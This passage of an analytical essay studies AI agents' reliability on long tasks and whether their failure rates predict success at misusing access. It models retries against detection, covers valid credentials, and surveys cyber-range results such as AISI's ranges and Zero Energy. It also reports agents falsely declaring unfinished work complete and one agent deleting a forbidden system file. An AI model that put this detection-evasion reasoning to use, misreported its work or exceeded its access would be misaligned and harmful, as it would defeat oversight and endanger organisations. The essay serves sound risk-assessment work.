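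The results depart from pⁿ most clearly in the task closest to real agent work, where the agent had to inspect each link in a hidden chain to find the next.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

No model completed more than a third of the 16-step chains. If errors were independent, Qwen2.5-72B would have completed about 0.87², or 76%, of them. Mittal also projected success rates for real benchmarks, including 42% at eight steps, from an average per-step reliability of 61%. That projection does not follow from the independent-error model, which gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the measured results are safer to rely on.

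Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also found a plateau followed by a collapse in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, which covers more than 3,100 runs in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots). They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 held fairly steady or declined gradually when tasks were only slightly longer, then abruptly began to fail almost every time. Web tasks broke down after very little lengthening, while operating-system and database tasks held up for longer. This pattern does not look like pⁿ, which loses the most percentage points at the start and then flattens out.

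Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and called independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One result they describe that departs from this model comes from Vending-Bench, in which an agent operates a simulated vending-machine business over very long runs. Capable models made a profit most of the time, but every model had some runs in which it went badly off course and seldom recovered. Chen and colleagues therefore expect runs to go either well or disastrously, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

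These studies disagree about the shape of the decline, partly because their designs differ. In Mittal's artificial tasks, one wrong value usually ruins the answer, so errors compound. Realistic tasks often have several routes to a correct result, which may be why Khanal and colleagues found a gentle decline among strong models. Resource limits can make success drop suddenly. Khanal and colleagues stopped any run that read more than 120,000 tokens (short chunks of text) or repeated an identical action three times within six steps, and an agent that needs more tokens than its limit allows will fail however reliable each step is.

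Most of the models in these experiments are also well behind the frontier of late 2026. Mittal's included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues' main results come from two 2025 models, and Khanal and colleagues tested no proprietary models. Agents that now finish a working week's worth of software work on METR's tests would not collapse at 16 links, so the performance levels in these studies are out of date. The general patterns may have held up better, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

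### What goes wrong during a long task

Wang and colleagues sorted failed runs into seven types. Two people labelled 40 runs independently and agreed reasonably well (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model agreed more closely with one of them (a kappa of 0.84) and then labelled the remaining runs. Poor planning, misread instructions, missed changes in the environment and the build-up of earlier errors accounted for 72.5% of the failures. Forgotten instructions, limited memory and false assumptions accounted for the rest.

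An error often persists because the agent assumes the faulty step was correct. Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose command failed because it lacked permission. The agent missed the error message and kept issuing commands that relied on a change it had never made. In a database example, an agent did not filter out deleted records in an early table and built all its later analysis on that table, so the result would be wrong even if every later step were correct.

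Agents also get stuck in loops. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures, including a study of software agents that reread files and repeated failed tool calls in long conversations. Khanal and colleagues tried to detect breakdowns automatically by measuring how varied an agent's recent tool choices were. They found the most breakdowns in two of the best models, up to 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest runs, and suggested that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies. But their measure flags rapid switching between tools, so it would miss an agent that calls the same tool repeatedly, and it could mistake healthy exploration for a breakdown. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how common loops are.

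Agents can lose track of their goal even when they still have the information they need. In one study that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed, web agents completed 40–50% of tasks in a short session but under 10% when the same tasks came after a long history, even though the model could still read the relevant information. The agents mostly lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops. Agents can also lose track of constraints. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told not to modify sensitive system files and later ran a script that deleted one, with the instruction still in its context. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that when software condenses an agent's history to save space, it can drop safety instructions that haven't yet been relevant.

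This kind of failure makes agents' unreliability less reassuring. An agent may fail at a planned misuse of its access because it forgets its goal, but it may also forget its limits and use access that its owner had forbidden.

Context loss makes long tasks harder, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the decline in success. Mittal gave models the same sequence of operations in three forms: one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, and all at once. With each doubling of length, the odds of success fell by about a third with the full history and by half with a shortened one. Giving the operations all at once lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same. The number of dependent operations seems to drive the decline. Shortening the history made it steeper, probably because the models needed a record of their earlier work to track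 their progress.

Finally, agents report success when they have failed. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done among the typical failures on long tasks. A study that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed found that models tend to invent plausible details when a request leaves out necessary ones. Automated tests don't always catch these failures. In research that Chen and colleagues cite, nearly 30% of software fixes that passed their tests behaved differently from the human-written fix. Benchmark success rates can therefore be too high, particularly on long tasks that are hard to check.

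### Do agents recover from their mistakes?

Recovery changes the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose an agent errs on a fraction 1 − p of its steps but notices and repairs a fraction r of those errors before they do damage. Its effective reliability per step becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With a per-step success rate of p = 0.99 and no recovery, an agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it repairs half its errors, it succeeds 61% of the time, and if it repairs nine in ten, 90%. An agent that repairs nine in ten can handle tasks about ten times as long as one that repairs none, at the same overall success rate, even though both make errors equally often.

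The closest thing to a direct measurement in these studies comes from Mittal, who scored each step of the longer runs and found that average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. However, these tasks are unusually unforgiving, because a wrong balance or edit corrupts everything that follows and the agent gets no warning. They test recovery from errors that the agent must notice on its own, which is probably the hardest kind.

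Early failure can also look like poor recovery. Khanal and colleagues found that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it finished a single subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They took this as a sign that a confused agent tends to stay confused, but the same pattern would appear if the longest tasks had harder opening steps.

Agents recover much better when something outside them points out the error. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a travel-planning test in which GPT-4 produced an acceptable final plan only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding external programs that checked and criticised the plans raised the best result to about 65%. Chen and colleagues report that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside evidence do not reliably improve it. Extra computing effort did not reliably help in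 another study Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed, partly because agents that made several attempts often couldn't tell which one had worked.

People often try to reduce these failures by having agents take notes. In their second set-up, Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notebook whose contents reappeared at every step. On the two longest ranges, the notebook lowered the partial-credit scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. They suggest that writing and rereading notes used up steps and space that the agents needed for the task.

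They also recommend splitting a long task into short pieces and restarting the agent for each one. This doesn't improve reliability unless something checks the pieces. If a task has five pieces and the agent completes each 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time. If a reliable check catches every failed piece and the agent gets one more try at it, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 82%. A person directing an agent can check its work this way, but an agent acting alone can do so only where failure is obvious.

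None of these experiments tested whether the frontier models of 2026 recover better from errors, so the answer has to be inferred. METR's time horizons offer some evidence that they do. Under the half-life model, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of task time, and one with a 16-hour horizon has about a 4% chance, so uncorrected errors per hour must have fallen by more than a factor of ten. Some of the improvement could come from making fewer mistakes, but the longest tasks involve debugging and experiments that seldom work the first time, so agents that finish them are probably correcting some of their own errors.

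OpenAI's figures are also consistent with agents getting better at recovering from their errors. In March 2026, its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks was 57% of their rate on tasks half as long, and by October that ratio had risen to 76%. A change in the tasks that staff delegate could also explain the increase.

Zhao proposes an experiment that would separate these explanations. Researchers would have agents attempt progressively longer portions of one long task many times, and would plant errors at known points. The share of planted errors that agents repaired would measure recovery directly, and the success rates on each portion would show whether the hazard rises or falls within a task.

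## Do failure rates on assigned work carry over to misuse?

An agent that can't repair a mistake can sometimes start again, but benchmark scores don't reflect this. METR scores each of an agent's six runs at a task separately, so an agent that fails five times and then succeeds gets a success rate of one in six, although misuse may need only one success. Whether failure rates on assigned work carry over to misuse therefore depends heavily on how many tries the agent gets before somebody stops it.

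### Retries and detection

Suppose an agent completes each stage of an abstract ten-stage chain 90% of the time. If any failure ends the attempt, the agent finishes the chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Now let the agent retry a failed stage as often as it likes, but give each try a 2% chance of failing in a way that somebody notices, which ends the whole attempt. A try then succeeds 90% of the time, ends everything 2% of the time, and leaves the agent free to try again the other 8% of the time. Those free retries only postpone the result, so the agent eventually completes the stage with probability 0.90/0.92, or about 98%. Over ten stages this gives

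(0.90 / 0.92)¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

If the chance of detection is 5% per try, the result is (0.90/0.95)¹⁰, or about 0.58.

The formula for repeating a whole attempt until somebody notices a failure also works for single stages, with p as the chance of completing a stage on one try and d as the share of failures that somebody notices. Over n stages, the agent's chance is

( p / (p + (1 − p)d) )ⁿ

The 2% and 5% cases correspond to d = 0.2 and d = 0.5. If people notice every failure, d is 1 and the formula reduces to pⁿ, the one-pass success rate. The lower d is, the less can be inferred about misuse from the one-pass rate.

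| Share of failures noticed | 90% per stage | 70% per stage |
|---|---|---|
| All (same as one pass) | 35% | 3% |
| Half | 58% | 14% |
| One in five | 80% | 44% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

An agent that completes each stage 70% of the time would finish a ten-stage chain about once in 35 single passes, so it would score as nearly incapable on a benchmark. If four in five of its failures go unnoticed and it can retry after those, it would finish 44% of the time.

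The agent could also repeat the whole chain. If nobody noticed its failures, the 90% agent would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent full attempts. If people notice one failure in five and the agent starts over after each unnoticed failure, its chance of success is 73%, compared with 80% when it retries single stages.

Several of the model's assumptions matter less than they might seem to:

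- Unlimited retries are not essential. With one retry per stage and 2% detection, the agent still finishes 75% of the time.
- Successful tries might also attract attention. If every try carries the same 2% or 5% risk whether or not it works, the results are 80% and 57%.
- Detection may not end the attempt at once. If people take longer to respond than the agent needs to finish, noticing a failure doesn't help them.

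The model also leaves out how long the misuse must stay secret after the last stage. If it must stay secret for a month and the daily chance of discovery is 2%, the 80% falls to about 44%, and retries cannot restore it.

Real-world values of d are hard to find. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the attack activity of current models noisy and fairly easy to detect. That suggests d is high where someone is monitoring, but it is weaker evidence about an agent working under a legitimate account.

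### Repeating the same mistake

The benefit of retries depends most on whether tries are independent. Some failures are random slips that a second try can fix, but others happen because the stage is beyond the agent's ability, and retrying doesn't help. Suppose half of the failures in the example are of the second kind. The agent then fails on 5% of stages however often it tries, and each try at the other stages succeeds about 95% of the time.

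| Share of failures that repeat on every try | No failures noticed | One in five noticed | Half noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 58% |
| Half | 60% | 54% | 46% |
| All | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If every failure recurs on each retry, retrying doesn't help and the one-pass rate on assigned work carries over exactly to misuse. If half of the failures recur, the agent finishes at most 60% of the time, even with unlimited undetected retries.

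Researchers who study repeated attempts often express the same effect as a smaller effective number of attempts. If k attempts have an average correlation ρ in whether they succeed, they are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this to competition mathematics, where a model answers a problem several times and the most common answer wins. The paper reports that the same model with the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed, so at a correlation of 0.3 eight attempts count as only 2.6 votes. Its researchers also examined the obvious remedy, giving each attempt a different strategy, and concluded that it doesn't work.

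An attacker needs only one successful attempt, not a majority. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on making a model's attempts more varied, also uses the formula for this case, though it calls the adjustment crude. With a correlation of 0.3 between attempts, ten full attempts at the example chain are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success falls from 99% to about 69%.

The evidence is mixed on how strongly failures are correlated across repeated attempts at the same task. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors on grade-school maths problems are closer to independent than to identical, since voting among several answers raised accuracy by 17.9 points without further training. Agents seem more consistent on longer tasks. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of METR's tasks near its time horizon. Khanal and colleagues cite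 a test of customer-service work in which GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. They present the 25% as a sign of unreliability, but it would have been about 2% if the attempts were independent.

Security tests show a similar division. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the security company's tests of an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded in an average of 28% of attempts on 11 multi-stage scenarios. It solved seven of them at least once but never solved the other four, evidently despite repeated attempts. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, the average success rate on the seven it solved was about 44%. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 82% of the time.

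Retrying helps an attacker more if the attacker can learn from each failure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which classifies potential misusers of openly released models, notes that a patient actor can wait for good conditions, recover from failed attempts and learn from them. An agent that starts each attempt with no record of what went wrong can't learn this way.

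Running many agents in parallel is already normal in ordinary work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, by mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Copies of one model will tend to fail at the same stages, so running many of them doesn't make their failures independent. They can still come across different opportunities, because they work on different assignments with different access.

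### Unfinished jobs

A chain of misuse can also benefit the attacker before it ends. On a single pass, the agent in the example finishes all ten stages only 35% of the time, but it completes 5.9 stages on average and gets through the first five 59% of the time. If the fifth stage yields a copy of a customer database, the 35% figure understates the risk.

On tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, the ten models Khanal and colleagues tested completed 51% of tasks in full but earned 61% of the available credit. This suggests that counting partial progress makes a modest difference on ordinary work.

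The value of a partial result depends on the purpose. Stolen data keeps its value if the agent fails at the next stage, but a payment the agent prepared and never sent is worth nothing. Failing partway tends to do more damage when the misuse is meant to stay hidden, because the agent leaves traces it would have removed at the end.

### What an agent learns from its own actions

An agent can't retry usefully unless it knows it has failed. On many assigned tasks it doesn't find out. A report with a wrong figure looks the same as a correct one, and agents often declare unfinished work complete. Attempts to gain access give clearer feedback, because a system accepts or rejects a login, and a file opens or doesn't.

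This kind of feedback suits current agents, which do best on work that software can check. A survey by Chen and colleagues found that a single pass-or-fail signal at the end of a task becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and that developers respond by building signals for each step. The stages of a credential-abuse chain that involve gaining access provide such signals without anyone having to build them.

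An agent may not know that it has been detected, because an administrator who sees a strange login may say nothing and start watching. The agent can't learn from a mistake it doesn't know it made, so practice doesn't improve its concealment the way it improves its handling of logins. To stay hidden, it would have to judge how its actions look to a particular group of people, and agents are weak at judgement.

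Lack of feedback also makes it riskier for an agent to keep retrying. If people notice one failure in five, an agent that repeats a hopeless step ten times has an 89% chance of being noticed. The loops that ruin agents' ordinary work would therefore make their misuse easier to notice. A careful human intruder would give up on the step much sooner, and a capable agent may learn to do the same, since a rejected login clearly signals that it should stop.

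### Starting with valid access

The second premise, that covert misuse is at least as long and hard as the tasks agents fail, is weakest when the agent already holds a credential. An outsider has to find a way into an organisation, and may have to gain further access, before reaching anything valuable. An agent with a broad credential can skip those stages. If this removes seven of the ten stages in the example, the chance of finishing in one pass rises from 35% to 73%. If the agent can retry and one failure in five is noticed, the chance of finishing rises from 80% to 94%.

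Valid access can also lower d, the chance that someone notices a failure, because actions under a legitimate account attract less suspicion than break-in attempts. If people notice only one failure in 20, the agent finishes even the full ten-stage chain 95% of the time.

The agent still has to find something worth doing, understand an unfamiliar payment or records system well enough to use it, get the action past controls such as a second approver, and stay hidden when the logs tie everything to its own account. If the credential gives only limited access, the agent must also extend that access. This can be very hard for a person, but an agent can sometimes do it. During Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that would let the holder of a restricted, read-only account take over the database. Irregular estimated that an experienced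 specialist would typically need several days to find and exploit such a flaw.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of starting with access by running the same agent through the same chain with and without initial access. The closest evidence is in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its cyber ranges are small, undefended company networks in which the attacker already has initial access, so the agent starts in a position close to that of one that an organisation has given a login. But the agent still has to gain more access as it goes, so the ranges test a longer chain than many misuses of a broad credential would need.

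### Security skill and general reliability

Even without retries or existing access, the failure rate on assigned work would be a poor guide to misuse if agents were unusually good or bad at the kind of work that misuse involves. Agents' success rates normally differ widely between kinds of work. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, Khanal and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B completed 12% of the software tasks and 68% of the web-research tasks, while GLM-4.5 Air completed 77% of the software tasks and 50% of the web-research tasks.

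In some measurements, models can complete longer security tasks than general software tasks. AISI estimates time horizons from short, self-contained security tasks. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process. On METR's chart, the same model could complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time. However, six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had timed experts on few of its longest tasks.

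On other measurements, agents do worse on security tasks than on general ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which used METR's method and ten professional security experts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours, a quarter of the 12 hours METR estimated using its own mix of tasks. A larger text budget closes much of this gap. GPT-5.3 Codex also reached three hours at first, but about 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it process five times as much text.

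Agents' skills at assigned work and at misuse seem to improve together. AISI estimated in February 2026 that security time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software time horizons. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AISI has suggested that skill at cyberattacks may be emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, developers can't make agents much more reliable at assigned work without also making them more capable of misuse.

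Success rates vary more within security work than they do on average between security and other work. On short tasks with a single objective, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 98% of the time at simulated network attacks and 91% at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 56% at evading detection. Much credential abuse requires hardly any security skill. An agent that already has payment rights needs to understand invoices, so its record on office work is more relevant than its record on security tasks.

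Refusal training could still keep success at misuse well below what an agent's skill allows. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public version, so its results measure skill alone. How much refusals would lower the success rate varies by model. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting attacks in a joint British and American test. Refusal training may also do little against an agent that uses a forbidden login to finish legitimate work, since nothing in its instructions looks like an attack.

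### Why the rates might carry over after all

The most persuasive reply is that benchmarks are easier than misuse, so agents would fail at misuse more often than their scores suggest. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing and people may disagree about whether somebody did it well. An agent misusing its access would have no written instructions, no scoring program and no assurance that the job is possible. METR, quoted by Witkin, adds that few of its tasks require an agent to use a limited resource sparingly. METR also expects competition with other agents to make tasks harder, and a security team is a similar kind of competitor.

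Models that do well on benchmarks can still fail at realistic work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. Security evaluations show a similar gap. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-objective challenges at least once, but only 19 of 197 challenges on real, current products with no planted flaws. Irregular also found that the model did worse when a task needed logical coherence over a long period or quick decisions under time pressure, and concluded that it remained unreliable at carrying out many kinds of cyber operation from start to finish.

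Irreversible errors strengthen the case. An agent that locks an account, deletes the records it needed or sends money to the wrong place may not be able to try again. In the retry model, such an error has the same effect as detection. If 2% of tries end in detection and another 3% in an irreversible error, the agent's chance of finishing the ten stages is 58%, the same as if 5% ended in detection.

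These arguments show that p is lower for misuse than for benchmark tasks, and perhaps much lower. They don't show that agents get only one attempt or must finish the whole chain. A low average also matters less to an attacker who can choose the target. The 19 products that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into are real, and an attacker could look for organisations that use them. An irreversible error, such as deleting records, may harm the owner even if it ruins the agent's plan.

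The case that failure rates carry over to misuse is weak when a human attacker directs the agent, because the attacker can discard failed runs. It is stronger when the agent acts unprompted. Such an agent gets few tries and its failures have serious consequences, so its situation is much closer to a single scored attempt, unless its credential has already reduced the chain to two or three stages.

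## How far do agents get in simulated network attacks?

The ten-stage chain in the retry examples used invented success rates. In cyber ranges, researchers can measure success by counting how many dependent steps an agent completes before it fails. The most useful published results come from AISI, which has built harder ranges as models solved the earlier ones.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

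AISI's corporate range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take control of all of it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. In both, AISI arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so a route to the end exists.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for the corporate attack, though AISI's later posts say 20. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each with a fixed token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8.

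Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the agent needed no special skill to achieve this. A test that stops an agent early therefore understates what a patient attacker could get from the same model.

The best single run reached step 22 of 32. The remaining ten steps would take an expert about eight of the 14 hours, roughly three times as long per step as the first 22, so the run got less than halfway through the work. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third.

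### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it averaged 22 steps over the ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the Cooling Tower range, so its failure there is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part.

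Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and AISI put the figure at three in a post later that month. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the range in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Four proprietary models had completed the range by then, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

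With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six successes with 26% to 88%. The improvement from the first version of Mythos Preview to the second could therefore be partly luck, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real gain more likely.

### What completion implies about each step

If all 32 steps are equally hard and errors are independent, an agent that completes the range with probability S gets each step right with probability S^(1/32). For the first Mythos Preview result, this is 0.3^(1/32), or about 96%. The last column of the table gives each model's estimated chance of finishing ten such steps, based on its own per-step rate.

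| Model on The Last Ones | Completed attempts | Implied reliability per step | Ten such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 93% | 49% |
| Mythos Preview (April) and GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | 96% | 69% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 98% | 85% |
| Best result reported by July | 7 of 10 | 99% | 89% |

These figures measure reliability after recovery, because a step counts as completed even if the agent makes a mistake and repairs it. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors could complete 96% of steps while getting only about 63% right on the first try. The ranges can't show how much of the improvement between models came from fewer mistakes and how much from better repair.

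The per-step figure also depends on how the designers divided up the attack. Three completions in ten on Cooling Tower imply only 84% per step, because the chain has seven steps. Cooling Tower's steps are probably bigger than the other range's, so the lower figure does not mean that the newer Mythos Preview became less reliable.

The average number of steps completed can help test whether every step is equally hard. With a 96% chance of success at each step, an agent would complete about 18 steps on average, and its failed attempts would end after about 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Kimi K3's nine failed attempts averaged about 15 steps, compared with about 10 expected under the equal-difficulty assumption. Both models got further before failing than they would have if every step were equally hard, which suggests that they completed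 most of the early steps reliably and then reached a few hard ones.

AISI found the same kind of stall in GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped progressing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI cautions that the number of steps alone can't show whether a model lacked the security skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The distinction matters because an attacker could do one hard step by hand, but would have to help throughout if the agent lost track of its plan.

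Failed attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a low price alone is not much use. But a model with a 10% chance of completing the attack would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, if nobody reacted to the earlier failures.

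### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a more realistic range, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route for the attacker. AISI tells the agent only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

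AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by an unrelated fault. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but that is a much stronger result than any on The Last Ones.

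Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the systems they met and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

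This is some of the best available evidence that frontier agents now recover from their own errors. On a network with no planned route, many of an agent's ideas will be wrong. An agent that worked for 15 or 40 hours and still succeeded every time must have abandoned bad ideas and continued, which the mid-2025 models in the chain-length experiments seldom did.

Zero Energy was easier than a real company in several ways, and AISI listed them:

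- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intrusions or responded to them.
- One of Windows' own protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems.

A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. This weakens the result as a test of breaking in from outside, but it matters less for credential abuse, because an agent with a company login already starts inside, usually with more access than these models had. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network. Comparing the two would give the first direct measure of how much easier an attack becomes when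 the agent starts with access.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He expects open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027.

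Other evaluators found less reliable agents. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested frontier systems on its own set of ranges and found them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The systems missed parts of the network that were open to attack, struggled with long chains after getting in, and gave very different results from run to run. The paper came out months before GPT-6 Astra, so its findings on long chains may be out of date. In Irregular's more recent *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built from real systems (38%), up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although GPT-6 Astra solves Zero Energy every time, it is still a long way from succeeding against any target it is given.

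### The 80% horizon on short security tasks

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's short security tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The April 2026 models were further ahead than this trend predicted. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a 16-minute horizon would take more than two years to reach 12 hours, the length of the longest task in AISI's set. Mythos Preview achieved a perfect record on the tasks of eight hours or more only about six months after Sonnet 4.5's release. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at security work, which explains some of the jump but probably not most of it. AISI was unsure whether the two April models were a one-off break from the trend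 or the start of a faster one.

AISI can no longer determine the best models' time horizons. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time, and without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges.

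AISI has too few ranges to calculate horizons from them, but the spring 2026 models did much better than earlier ones on both the ranges and the short tasks. The short tasks measure whether an agent has the skills, and the ranges add the difficulty of linking them together. Models that scored near 100% on the longest of the short tasks completed The Last Ones in only three to six of every ten attempts, so linking the steps was still a source of failure at that point.

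AISI has also published RepliBench, a benchmark for the abilities an AI system would need to replicate itself. Self-replication matters for misuse because a copy on a machine outside the developer's control could keep operating after staff had withdrawn the original agent's credentials. RepliBench dates from spring 2025, about a year before any model completed a range, so its first scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. In March 2026 AISI added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the sealed environments meant to contain them.

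### What the ranges leave out

The conditions on the two corporate ranges differ from a real network in ways that mostly make the attack easier.

| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route planted by the designers | Yes | No |
| Automated defences | None | Yes |
| Security staff who respond to alerts | None | None |
| Models' safeguards against attacks | Off for US models in the July test | Off |
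| Agent directed to attack | Yes | Yes |

Agents face no penalty for setting off alarms on The Last Ones, so in the retry model d, the share of failures that somebody notices, is zero. An agent can try a step, fail noisily and try again until its tokens run out. The completion rates therefore estimate what an agent could do on an unmonitored network, and a company with good monitoring should expect lower ones. Automated defences made Zero Energy somewhat harder, but nobody reviewed what they detected.

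AISI switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A member of the public using GPT-6 Astra would encounter refusals and classifiers that block attack activity. These protect against outsiders who use the developer's service, but they protect less with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

AISI says that better software around the model, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve on the Zero Energy results. It also expected Mythos Preview to do better on The Last Ones if given more than 100 million tokens.

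AISI directed the agents to attack, so completing a range shows an agent's ability to attack but not its inclination to do so. An agent with a 98% chance of completing each step of an attack could still never start one.

### Out-of-scope attacks in simulation

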